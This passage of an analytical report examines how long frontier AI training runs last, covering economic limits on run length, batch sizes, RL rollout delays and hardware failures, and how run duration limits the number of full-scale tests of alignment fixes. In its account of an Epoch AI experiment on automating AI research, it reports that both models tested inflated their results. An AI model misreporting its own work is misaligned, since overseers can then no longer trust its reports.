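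In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed this literature and gave a best guess of 10× a year, including progress in post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* settles on about 20×, with an interval from 2× to 200×. It estimates how quickly developers can catch up with an existing capability. These developers can train on the outputs of a stronger model, which the leading developer can't, so the figure is less relevant to frontier runs.

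The table shows the limit for each estimate, assuming hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year. Only the 8.6-month limit is Epoch's own result, and the others come from putting each rate into the same two equations. The lowest rate, 2.23, is Ho's reading of a study of the sources of algorithmic progress.

| Source of the estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Limit with better hardware and algorithms | Limit if budgets also grow 2.4× a year and the developer adds chips |
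|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's reading of the study of sources | 2.23× | 10.9 months | 8.4 months |
| Epoch AI (2025), *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 8.6 months | 6.9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 5.7 months | 4.9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 9× | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| Anson Ho's best guess (2026) | 10× | 4.6 months | 4.0 months |
| MIRI | 20× | 3.6 months | 3.3 months |

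If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the trend in training time would have reached the 4.6-month limit in mid-2025. But Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times a year allows limits from about 12 months down to less than three, so we can't tell from the table how long a run should be.

These rates may also overstate the benefit of waiting. The formula should include only the improvement that a developer can't get without starting later. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the study behind the lowest rate, argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefits grow with computation. These were the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. According to Ho's description of the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3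 times as efficient as an LSTM at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computation.

Frontier developers have used both changes for years. They gain more from these changes by training with more computation, which they can do today if they have the chips, so waiting another year would add little. This reasoning favours a low value for algorithmic progress in the formula and therefore a longer limit. Ho is cautious about the study, though, because it extrapolates to frontier-like scales from experiments that used about 100,000 times less computation.

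He also thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, and a developer can sometimes introduce new data during a run. The K2 team did this when it changed its data mixture halfway through pretraining. A developer can also use post-training methods invented long after its pretraining began. Suppose algorithms improve 3 times a year, and half of that improvement, measured in logarithms, could benefit the rest of a run as soon as it arrived. The limit would rise from 8.6 months to about 10.9. If algorithms improved 10 times a year, it would rise from 4.6 months to about 6.1.

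Changing methods during a run has its own drawbacks. A comment under the early copy of *The longest training run* gives the example of OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2. OpenAI kept altering the agent's design and settings while it trained. The company later trained a new agent from scratch with the final design, which took only 20 percent as much training. Switching to new chips can cause similar trouble, because the best shape for a model depends partly on the memory and number formats of the chips it trains on.

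The fall in one model's training cost provides a check that doesn't require separating algorithms from hardware. In the interview with Filan, Sevilla cites an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that GPT-2 cost around $100,000 to train in 2019. About five years later, Karpathy trained an equivalent model for about $700. The cost had fallen by a factor of 2.7 a year from all causes, which implies that the longest run worth doing is about 12 months. But GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, so the example misses any gains that appear only at larger scales.

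The most defensible range for the longest run worth doing is about five to nine months. The low end applies if progress is fast and developers can't adopt it during a run, and the high end applies if progress is about threefold a year. A run of more than a year would make sense only if algorithms were improving more slowly than in almost all of these estimates, or if developers could adopt most improvements during a run.

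### A test on 95 training runs

Developers may not use the formula for the best run length. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, came out of a 2023 mentorship programme that paired Epoch researchers with Harvard students. It uses 95 of 746 training runs from Epoch's data, excluding the rest mainly because their records lacked a duration.

The longest of the 95 training runs, from 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months. The post compared it with four versions of Epoch's limit, updated with a newer rate of algorithmic progress. The run exceeded only the strictest version, 5.4 months, which assumed that hardware and algorithms improve and budgets grow. This is weak support for the other versions, since none of the 95 runs would have exceeded any limit above six months.

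The data fitted the assumptions about how developers decide much less well. Developers who timed their runs to get the most computation per dollar would generally buy recent chips, but the average run used a type of chip that had been on the market for 2.54 years, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. The average age was almost the same, 2.53 years, for runs of more than 100 hours, and rose to three years for runs above a threshold of computation.

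Epoch's formula also implies that developers trade run length against hardware quality. Of two runs that end at the same time, the longer one started earlier and should have worse chips. The post found no such relationship in any year except 2016, for which it had only four runs. But even a real trade-off would be hard to see in this data, because measured hardware quality varied so little. The post gave each type of chip one price and assumed that every run used its chips equally well, and most of the chips in the sample were of just two types.

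Another result shows more clearly that developers weren't following the formula. Longer runs got far more computation per dollar, and the relationship was strong even among the biggest runs. Training longer would not have helped a developer already at the best length. Part of the relationship comes from the post's method, which calculated computation per dollar by multiplying chip quality by run length. But the result suggests that most developers stopped well short of the length that would have made the best use of their chips, which is compatible with the formula as an upper limit.

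Many of the developers contacted for the post didn't reply or said they couldn't discuss the matter. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that progress in hardware and software is too hard to predict for researchers to plan around it in this way. They also made the second-hand claim that GPT-4 took longer to train because OpenAI changed hardware partway through.

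The post concluded with more than 95 percent confidence that Epoch's formula doesn't describe how developers chose the length of past runs, and with 85 percent confidence that it won't describe future choices either. It still described the limits as plausible. It roughly estimated that runs before 2030 would last at most about six months, based on the longest run in the data and the trend in each year's longest run. Most of the 95 runs were not frontier runs, and all predate the large clusters of the mid-2020s, so the findings may not apply to today's leading developers.

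### Objections about hardware

The post makes two further objections, both about how developers buy and use chips. The formula treats hardware as improving a little every day, but a new generation appears only every one to two years. A developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks will therefore usually get no better hardware.

Waiting for a new generation of chips makes sense when it is close enough. If the new chips will deliver twice as much computation per dollar, waiting is worthwhile when they arrive in the first half of the time left before the deadline. A developer with eight months left should wait for chips due within four months and otherwise start immediately. The best run length therefore depends on when new chips are released and can differ by several months between developers.

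The objection has little effect on the overall limit because hardware contributes little to it. At the 2025 rates, algorithms account for 1.10 of the combined growth rate of 1.40. If chips stopped improving, the limit would rise only from 8.6 months to 10.9. Algorithms also improve in jumps, but Epoch AI doesn't expect this to change its conclusions much.

In practice, a frontier developer often has to choose its chips long before a run begins. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year and that building a data center for hundreds of thousands typically takes one to two years, although xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

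The other objection is that Epoch's formula counts the full price of the cluster against one model, even though the developer can use the same chips after the run for its next model, for experiments or for serving customers. This makes long runs look better than they are, because a longer run seems to get more value out of chips that would otherwise sit idle.

The extreme case is a developer that rents its chips by the hour, so the computation it gets per dollar doesn't depend on the length of the run. It should wait until just before the deadline and then rent an enormous number of the latest chips for a very short time. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't apply to a developer that rents a small fraction of the available chips. The largest runs can't be done in such a short burst, because nobody has enough spare chips to rent out and training can't spread across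 an unlimited number of chips. Reuse and rental both favour shorter runs, so neither undermines the formula as an upper limit on run length.

A developer that can't get more chips, however, may accept a longer run than it would like. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. To continue the growth of earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations of pretraining. That run would probably have occupied around half of the chips for three months, which Josh You thought would be "pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed chips for customers and experiments. In principle, the same run on a quarter of OpenAI's chips would take six months and leave more for other work.

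### The pressure to release

Sevilla replied to the test in a comment under the post. He still considers the argument sound as an upper limit and expects a ceiling of about a year to roughly hold while hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. But he agrees that developers also consider other things. As he understands it, they mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later.

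Epoch's formula helps explain why this pressure can make runs much shorter than the limit. A run of length L achieves a fraction gL · e^(1 − gL) of the maximum effective compute per dollar possible by the same finishing date, where g is now the combined growth rate. At 2025 rates, the best length is 8.6 months. A six-month run still achieves 94 percent of the maximum, a 4.3-month run 82 percent, and a three-month run 67 percent. A two-month run, roughly the length Elon Musk forecast for pretraining the largest Grok model, achieves about half.

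The last few months before the limit therefore barely improve a developer's position relative to its rivals. A developer that stops at six months gives up only 6 percent of the maximum, which users probably wouldn't notice, and can start earning money more than two months sooner. A two-month run gives up more, but the developer can make up for it by buying about twice as many chips, if training can use them efficiently. If algorithms improve by 10 times a year, as Ho guesses, a three-month run achieves 92 percent of the maximum. The typical run lengths of 2024 would then have been close to the best choice even without commercial pressure.

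A frontier model also loses its commercial value quickly. In a June 2026 passage quoted by Willison (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball argues that a developer earns back much of the cost of training in the few months after release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay leaves less time to earn high margins. Ball was writing about US government restrictions on access, but a longer training run has the same effect because it delays release.

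GPT-5 is the best-documented example of a company choosing an earlier release over a larger run. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding and that many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Several months of new pretraining, followed by post-training, would have taken too long. According to Transformer, OpenAI could have waited another year in the hope of a much larger and better model. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 instead. Both accounts are outsiders' reconstructions of the decision, but they fit what Sevilla says about developers in general.

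Commercial pressure can lengthen training as well as shorten it. A company whose model is still behind its competitors' may decide to keep training it, because releasing a weak model, like releasing late, loses attention and customers. The pressure to release early is strongest when the model is already good enough to sell and further training improves it only slowly.

The limit is most useful for ruling out extreme cases. Multi-year training runs are very unlikely while algorithms keep improving at anything like their recent pace, so longer runs can't keep reducing the number of full-scale tests of alignment fixes indefinitely. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI's forecast of how far training can grow this decade, assumes runs of two to nine months. The formula can't predict where within the limit a developer's next run will fall, such as whether it will last two months or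 eight. That depends on how many chips the company has, how well training can use them all at once, and when its competitors plan to release.

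## Why adding chips does not shorten a run without limit

More chips can shorten a training run, but each addition saves less time than the last. Training is a sequence of steps, and every step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so even a developer with unlimited chips has to do the steps one after another. The duration of a run is:

number of steps × time per step + time lost to interruptions

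Extra chips reduce the number of steps or the time per step only up to a point, and they make interruptions more frequent. Developers can still speed up pretraining a lot by spending more money, but they can speed up RL less this way because the model may need hours to finish the tasks it learns from.

### The steps of pretraining

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change every parameter to reduce the prediction error on that batch, and apply the change. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, roughly as Meta did for most of Llama 3 405B. This takes 937,500 steps. If each step lasts five seconds, the run takes 54 days.

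Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to repeat the calculation for a real model. Reflection pretrained Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. The first 3,547 steps covered 178.5 billion tokens, or about 50 million per step. If the batch size stayed the same, the whole run took about 473,000 steps. It lasted 21.9 days, of which 77 percent was productive, so each step took about three seconds. Beam's run took half as many steps as the example, despite using more text, because its batches were three times as large.

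### Larger batches

A developer with twice as many chips can double the batch size. Each chip then does as much work per step as before, so a step takes about the same time but covers twice as much text. Whether the run needs half as many steps depends on how much the larger batch improves each step.

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would reduce the error fastest. Each piece of text gives a different estimate of it, and a batch averages these estimates. In a small batch the average is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each step much more useful. In a very large batch the average is already close to the true gradient, so doubling the batch uses twice the computation for almost the same step.

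McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, showed how to predict where this change happens. They measured the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. On eight tasks, from recognising images to playing the video game Dota 2, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The noise scale rises as a model improves, so larger batches become useful later in training.

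The critical batch size marks the middle of the transition. With B for the batch size and C for the critical batch size, the result of McCandlish and colleagues is equivalent to two equations for the steps and data needed to reach a given level of performance:

steps = fewest possible steps × (1 + C/B)

data = least possible data × (1 + B/C)

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. Getting within 25 percent of the minimum number of steps takes five times the minimum data, and therefore five times the minimum computation.

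*Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens. It also quotes an earlier formula, fitted to a model with 302 million parameters, that puts the critical batch size at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 15 trillion training tokens, this gives about 36 million tokens. The table applies that figure to the 54-day example, assuming the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size so that each step still takes five seconds.

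| Tokens per batch | Chips | Steps | Days | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1× | 937,500 | 54 | 1× |
| 36 million | 2.25× | 577,000 | 33 | 1.4× |
| 72 million | 4.5× | 433,000 | 25 | 2.1× |
| 144 million | 9× | 361,000 | 21 | 3.5× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 288,000 | 17 | Unlimited |

Nine times as many chips make the run only 2.6 times as fast. With the 144-million-token batch, the developer also needs more text, about 52 trillion tokens, and may not have enough good text. Reflection had 13.7 trillion unique tokens for Beam and already went through its data 1.7 times on average.

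The formula may be too pessimistic, since it extrapolates from a small model trained on far less data. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens and found almost no difference in the final error, although the formula puts the critical size for that run at only 1.2 million tokens. For Beam, the formula gives 44 million tokens, slightly less than the batch Reflection used. If the true critical sizes are several times larger, pretraining can go considerably faster than in the table before it requires much more computation. Studies also define the critical size differently, so a figure from one doesn't fit exactly into another's equations.

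Developers can save steps without wasting much data by starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical batch size rises. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* to train a model with 1 billion parameters to a slightly lower error than the original run, with 43 percent fewer steps. The same saving would shorten the 54-day example to 31 days. Frontier developers may gain less, because Meta already increased the batch size in stages when it trained Llama 3.

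Larger training sets counteract these savings. If the critical size grows as D^0.47, the number of steps at that size grows as D^0.53, so four times as much text requires about twice as many steps. Runs will get longer as a developer adds data unless it also shortens each step.

### The time each step takes

Instead of enlarging the batch, a developer can divide the same batch among more chips so that each step finishes sooner. But the parts of a step must happen in sequence. Text passes through the model's layers one after another, the gradient calculation passes back through them in reverse, and the chips must then combine their results before the next step can begin.

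*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) presents a theoretical model of how far developers can divide this work among chips. They can give each chip part of the batch, part of each layer, a few whole layers, or some of the model's experts (sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens). All four methods require chips to exchange data.

Communication eventually limits how much time a run can save by dividing each batch among more chips. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its share of the text, and then the groups add their gradients together. With N groups and P parameters, each group has to receive at least 2P(N − 1)/N numbers per step, which is nearly 2P when N is large. Doubling the number of groups therefore halves each group's computation but barely changes its communication. After enough doublings,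 the chips spend most of each step waiting for data.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph applied their model to a three-month run on chips and connections typical of 2024. Chips would start to lose efficiency when a run exceeded about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly 100 times the largest run at that time. Faster connections that already existed could raise this to about 10³⁰. Above 10³¹, a three-month run would be impossible, because every message between chips takes some minimum time, however short the message, and training needs an enormous number of messages in sequence. Better connections could add at most another factor of 100. After that, larger runs would require larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers.

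At the assumed growth rate, the largest runs would reach 10²⁸ operations around the end of 2027. A developer that wanted results in one month instead of three would run into the same problems earlier, because it would need about three times as many chips for the same computation. The real limits are probably somewhat lower than these estimates, which leave out several smaller overheads.

Developers already lose much of their chips' capacity within each step. Beam's pretraining used at most 21 percent of its chips' theoretical speed. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that this share, called utilisation, fell from 22 to 16 percent when Microsoft AI doubled its cluster from 4,096 to 8,192 chips and redesigned the model with more and smaller experts. Twice the chips did only about 1.45 times as much useful work. Engineers later raised utilisation to 20 percent, which raised the gain to about 1.8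 times. Microsoft AI attributes the drop mainly to the redesign, which gave the chips smaller pieces of work, so the drop doesn't show the effect of cluster size alone. Better software can also shorten a step without new chips. Reflection cut Beam's step time by 10 percent by replacing one small program that had been holding up communication.

Microsoft pretrained MAI-Thinking-1's base model on 30 trillion tokens. At 20 percent utilisation on 8,192 chips, this would take about 18 days without interruptions. Both companies therefore pretrained capable models in about three weeks with fewer than 10,000 chips. But each run used less than a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations that GPT-5's pretraining would have needed to continue the growth of earlier GPT models. Completing 10²⁷ operations in three weeks would require more than 100 times as many of the same chips, working together just as efficiently.

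### Waiting for rollouts in RL

In RL, the model generates its own training data, so in the basic method each update must wait for a batch of scored rollouts. The updated model then generates the next batch. If each cycle takes 30 minutes, 5,000 updates take 104 days, almost twice as long as the pretraining example. A run of several thousand updates is realistic, since Microsoft AI sustained its RL runs for "thousands of steps".

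Agent tasks make the wait much longer. The median for software engineering at Microsoft AI was 93 minutes, the longest Lambert reports, compared with 7 minutes for mathematics and science and 51 for web research. A typical software-engineering rollout involved 249 turns, and in each one the model took an action and received the result. Each turn depends on the previous one, just as each training step does.

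More chips let a developer run more rollouts at once but don't speed up each rollout nearly as much. Running fewer rollouts on each chip can make each one faster. In Reflection's tests on eight chips, Beam generated 36 tokens per second per session with 64 simultaneous coding sessions and 135 with eight sessions. Each session ran almost four times as fast, but the chips produced only about half as many tokens in total. Faster generation also doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for a program to compile or tests to finish.

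If every update has to wait for all the rollouts in its batch, it takes at least as long as the slowest one. In Beam's RL, the median rollout took about 12 minutes and only 2 percent took more than an hour. But if rollout times are independent, a batch of 100 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one that takes more than an hour. Reflection found that about one training step in five included a rollout of more than six hours. At that rate, a run of 5,000 updates that waited for every rollout would spend at least 250 days on those steps alone. Most of the chips would be idle for much of that time.

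### Training on stale data

Asynchronous RL avoids most of this waiting. Some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the model as soon as they have enough finished rollouts. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, most large-scale RL for language models still alternated between generating and training. Several of the largest published runs have since used the asynchronous method.

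Reflection's system sends new parameters to the generating chips after every update. A rollout in progress continues with the updated model, so several versions can contribute to one long rollout. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a similar design for an earlier open model. Reflection also sets a deadline for each kind of task and discards rollouts that miss it.

The drawback is that the model learns from actions that an older version chose. RL algorithms usually correct for this by weighting each action by the probability that the current model would choose it, divided by the probability that the older version would. As the versions diverge, some of these weights become very large, and a few rollouts can dominate the update. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that this makes the gradient noisier and training less efficient. In Beam's case, the data was on average five versions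 old, and Reflection reported stable training throughout.

RL can finish sooner if it can use older data. The training chips keep updating the model while a rollout is in progress, and each update makes the rollout's first tokens one version older. Suppose rollouts take 93 minutes and training works well only with data up to five versions old. The developer then has to leave about 19 minutes between updates, so a run of 5,000 updates takes 65 days. If training also works well with data 64 versions old, the developer can update the model every minute and a half, and the run takes five days.

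*COPC* (2026) suggests the higher tolerance is possible. Its method corrects both the weight of each old action and the estimate of how good that action was. Training with it was 1.7 times as fast as with a common synchronous algorithm, and its advantages persisted when the data was 64 updates old. It is unclear whether such tolerance carries over to the largest runs, where rollouts last for hours and many are much longer than the median.

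Limits on stale data can also change what the model learns. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while a rollout is in progress from the delay while it waits in a queue. It warns that simply discarding the oldest data may reject harder problems more often, because they tend to produce longer rollouts. Deadlines could have a similar effect. This matters for alignment fixes because some unwanted behaviour may appear mainly during long tasks, where a fix would lose the most training data.

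### How long published RL runs take

Reflection's RL campaign is one of the largest that a developer of open models has described. It ran for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GB300 chips, or about 7 million chip-hours. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that RL for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, or about 260,000 chip-hours. Reflection's run used about 27 times as many chip-hours, on faster chips, but took only a third longer. Developers have greatly increased RL computation mostly by using more chips at once.

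RL seems to take up a growing share of training time. All of Olmo 3's post-training in 2025 took only about a sixth of the total time. Beam's RL alone took longer than its pretraining and four days of mid-training combined, and used more than twice as many chip-hours as pretraining. Reflection doesn't give times for supervised fine-tuning, for training a second specialist for safety and conversation, or for merging the two specialists, so post-training as a whole may have taken longer.

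These models come from different companies with different aims, so they don't amount to a measured trend. Training specialists in parallel, as the K2 team did, can also keep RL short. Each of Kimi K3's specialists covered one combination of subject and reasoning-effort level. Cognition instead trained all effort levels of its coding model in a single run, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

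Developers have a reason to run RL for longer, because their models are still improving when it ends. Beam's score on a software-engineering benchmark rose from 35 to 41 percent over the last fifth of the RL run, which lasted about six days, and Reflection saw no sign of a plateau. Cognition started from Kimi K3, which had already had extensive RL, and still gained 5 to 6 percentage points on many benchmarks. The length of these runs was therefore partly a choice, within the economic limit on how long any run is worth continuing. A developer that only wanted to test an alignment fix could stop sooner but might miss behaviour that appears late in the run.

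### Time lost to failures

Large clusters break down often, and in pretraining a single faulty chip can stop the whole run. These interruptions lengthen a run even if no one pauses it for safety reasons. Meta logged 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused nearly four-fifths of those. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on effective training, largely because its software handled almost all the failures without much human help.

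If each chip fails at the same rate, a cluster with twice as many chips stops twice as often. At the rate Meta recorded, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. A typical restart of Beam's pretraining took roughly an hour, including the return to full speed. With restarts that slow, the 100,000-chip cluster would make almost no progress.

Reflection AI breaks down this hour for the run's 103 restarts. Training usually resumed after about ten minutes, then took another 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of normal speed. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. Before the last fifth of the run, Reflection adjusted how often it saved checkpoints, improved its detection of faulty hardware and made several other fixes. These changes raised the share of time spent on steps that counted towards the final model from 73 to 92 percent. At that rate, the whole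 run would have taken about 17 days instead of 22. Saving those five days by adding chips would have required almost 30 percent more of them, even if speed had risen in proportion to the number of chips.

A run that fails loses all the work since its last checkpoint. If a developer saves a checkpoint every hour, a failure destroys half an hour of work on average. Saving more often reduces this loss but can hold up training. Microsoft AI copies the model's state to ordinary memory, then resumes training while a separate process writes the copy to storage. It also made saving more than ten times as fast, and it keeps spare processes ready to take over when something fails. Like Reflection, it used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight in reserve.

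These methods have improved since Llama 3, but published figures don't show that developers now lose a smaller share of their time. Reflection's 2026 figure for the whole Beam run, 77 percent, is lower than Meta's figure for 2024, although it includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work.

RL can tolerate many failures better than pretraining can. During Beam's RL, around four-fifths of the chips were generating rollouts, and the system could usually replace a failed chip without stopping the rest. When a fault took down several racks at once, the run lost only about 7 percent of the rollout groups in one batch. A failure among the chips that updated the model was more serious because the whole job had to restart from a checkpoint.

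## How run duration sets the number of full-scale tests

A developer that tests one fix at a time can do four full-scale tests in two years if each training run takes three months and the rest of the repair cycle takes another three. If runs take nine months, it can do only two. Tripling the run length halves the number of tests, rather than cutting it to a third, because the rest of the cycle still takes three months. The effect on alignment depends on how much each test builds on earlier ones and how much more capable models become between tests.

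### The basic count

Let d be run duration, o the overhead (the time that diagnosis, design and evaluation take outside the run) and T the period available for testing. The number of consecutive tests is:

T / (d + o)

The table gives the result for a 24-month period. A fraction means the last test is still under way when the period ends.

| Run duration | 1 month of overhead | 3 months of overhead | 6 months of overhead |
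|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 3 months | 6 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 2 | 1.6 |

Duration matters most when the overhead is small. Lengthening runs from three months to nine reduces the number of tests a developer can run by 60 percent if the overhead is one month, but by 40 percent if it is six.

Developers don't publish figures for this overhead. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimated that a leading model took about three months to train and that one to two years passed between frontier releases. That left 9 to 21 months for everything else, including all work to make models more capable, so the overhead for a single fix was probably much shorter. Releases have also sped up. In 2026, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI came out before Epoch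 AI had finished writing up a test of their predecessors.

AI could shorten the overhead by doing more of the research, but some of that work is hard to speed up. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, argues in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. The work still slows down wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check itself.

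*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one example, in which Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a post-training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The better attempt achieved 15 percent of the paper's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Both models reported inflated results, so people had to check everything the models submitted. Such checking would be part of the overhead for an alignment fix.

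If AI did remove the overhead, run duration would matter more. With no overhead, a developer could do eight three-month tests in two years but fewer than three nine-month ones, so tripling the duration would cut the count to a third.

The period T is even harder to estimate. One natural end point is when AI systems can replace human AI researchers, because progress may then become too fast for people to follow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If that leaves 12 months, a developer with three months of overhead per test can do two tests if runs last three months, or one if they last nine. Owen and Bye concluded in October 2026 that AI was improving exceptionally fast but was still far from automating AI research, which suggests a longer period. Doubling T doubles the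 number of tests, so this disagreement matters about as much as whether runs last three months or nine.

### When runs follow back to back

A developer with an expensive cluster may not want to leave it idle while researchers study the last model. If the developer starts each run as soon as the previous one ends, it completes more runs, but what it learns from one run comes too late to use in the next.

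Suppose runs and overhead both take three months. The first run ends in month 3, and the second begins at once. Researchers have a fix for the first model's faults in month 6, just as the third run begins, so the second run repeats those faults and the third is the earliest that can include the fix. In 24 months the developer completes eight runs, but because each builds on the one before last, they form two interleaved sequences of four.

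The developer has twice as many trials as it would if it paused after each run, but no more opportunities to build on an earlier result. Similarly, training several models at once lets a developer compare several fixes, but all of them are based on what researchers knew when the runs began.

Longer runs make the delay worse. With back-to-back runs, the time from the start of one run to the start of the first run that can use its lessons is:

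d × (1 + o/d, with o/d rounded up to a whole number)

If runs are back to back and each is followed by three months of overhead before a fix is ready, three-month runs put six months between the start of one run and the start of the first run that can include its lessons. For nine-month runs, the gap is 18 months. Researchers have the fix in month 12, but the second run is already under way and the third doesn't begin until month 18. The third run ends in month 27, so no run completed in the first two years includes a lesson from an earlier one. If the developer instead paused for three months after the first run, the second would include the fix and finish in month 21, leaving three months of the two years to evaluate it.

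When runs are much shorter than the overhead, the time needed to diagnose faults and design fixes limits how fast researchers can learn. If runs take two months and the overhead still takes three, researchers can't apply a lesson from one run until the third run after it.

Developers can reduce the delay by evaluating checkpoints before a run ends. If Anthropic found a fault halfway through a nine-month run and needed three months to work out a fix, the fix would be ready six weeks before the next run began. This only works for faults already visible in an unfinished model. The fix for a fault that appears late in RL would still come too late for the next run.

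A developer can also choose to leave a gap, as Anthropic did in late 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. The run had been due to start in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that Anthropic wanted the time partly to improve alignment. By the count above, a six-week gap covers half of a three-month overhead. It helps with fixes that were well advanced in November, but a fix for a newly discovered fault would probably still miss the run.

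### Pretraining fixes and RL fixes

The right value of d depends on which training stage the fix changes. Each pretraining fix needs a new base model and new post-training, while several RL fixes can share one base model.

Suppose pretraining takes three months, RL takes one, and the overhead is three. A pretraining fix then takes seven months to test, because it requires rerunning both stages, and an RL fix takes four. Two years therefore allow about three tests of a pretraining fix or six of an RL fix. If the overhead falls to one month, the numbers rise to almost five and to 12. RL fixes gain more from faster diagnosis and evaluation because training takes up less of their cycle.

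RL fixes are faster to test than pretraining fixes, but this advantage shrinks as RL takes up more of the total training time. In the time it took to train Olmo 3 once from scratch, a developer could have repeated its post-training six times. For Beam, which has much longer RL, testing an RL fix would take a little over half as long as testing a pretraining fix. If other frontier developers have also given RL a larger share of training time, their RL fixes are no longer as quick to test, even though pretraining has become shorter.

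Several RL tests on one base model also provide less evidence than the same number of tests on different base models, because they only show whether a fix works on that model's tendencies. The next base model will be trained on different data and will probably have more parameters. It may respond differently to the same rewards, so the developer still has to test the fix on it.

### If runs keep getting longer

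The count falls further if each run takes longer than the last. Let d₀ be the length of a run today and r its annual growth rate. A run that starts at time t lasts d₀e^(rt), so the developer completes runs at a rate of one over that length. Adding up this rate over the whole period gives the approximate number of back-to-back runs, ignoring overhead:

∫ dt / (d₀e^(rt)) = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (r·d₀)

The integral is from 0 to T. Suppose runs take three months today and lengthen by a factor of 1.4 a year, the rate that Epoch AI measured for 2020 to 2025. Then d₀ is 0.25 years, r is ln 1.4, or about 0.336, and about 7.6 runs fit in three years. If runs stayed at three months, 12 would fit. The formula's result is slightly too low because it treats runs as happening at a continuous rate. If runs are scheduled one after another, with each run's length fixed when it begins, eight just fit.

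Most of the loss comes late in the period. The developer completes about 3.4 runs in the first year, 2.4 in the second and 1.7 in the third. By the end of the third year, a run takes about eight months. If run duration kept growing indefinitely, the total would level off at about 12 runs. But the growth would stop soon after the third year, because runs would reach the economic limit of 8.6 months. After that, the developer could do about 1.4 runs a year.

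Overhead reduces the effect of growth in run duration, because it doesn't lengthen with the runs. If the developer pauses for three months after each run, the same growth reduces the number of tests in three years from six to about 4.5, a loss of a quarter, compared with more than a third without the pauses.

These figures assume that training runs keep getting longer, a trend that may have ended. If pretraining runs stay at about two months, the length Elon Musk forecast for the largest Grok model, a developer could complete 18 of them back to back in three years. The assumption of growth now applies mainly to RL, where developers still have reasons to train for longer.

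### What a lost test costs

Suppose each test of a fix has a 30 percent chance of success and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one of n tests succeeds is:

1 − 0.7ⁿ

If each test has a 30 percent chance of finding a working fix, four tests succeed with probability 0.76 and two with 0.51, so halving the number of tests reduces the chance of success by about a third. The loss is smaller for an easy problem. With a 70 percent chance per test, the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.91. For a very hard problem, with a 5 percent chance per test, it falls from 0.19 to 0.10, almost by half. Run duration therefore has the largest proportional effect on the faults that researchers understand least, because each test is less likely to find a fix.

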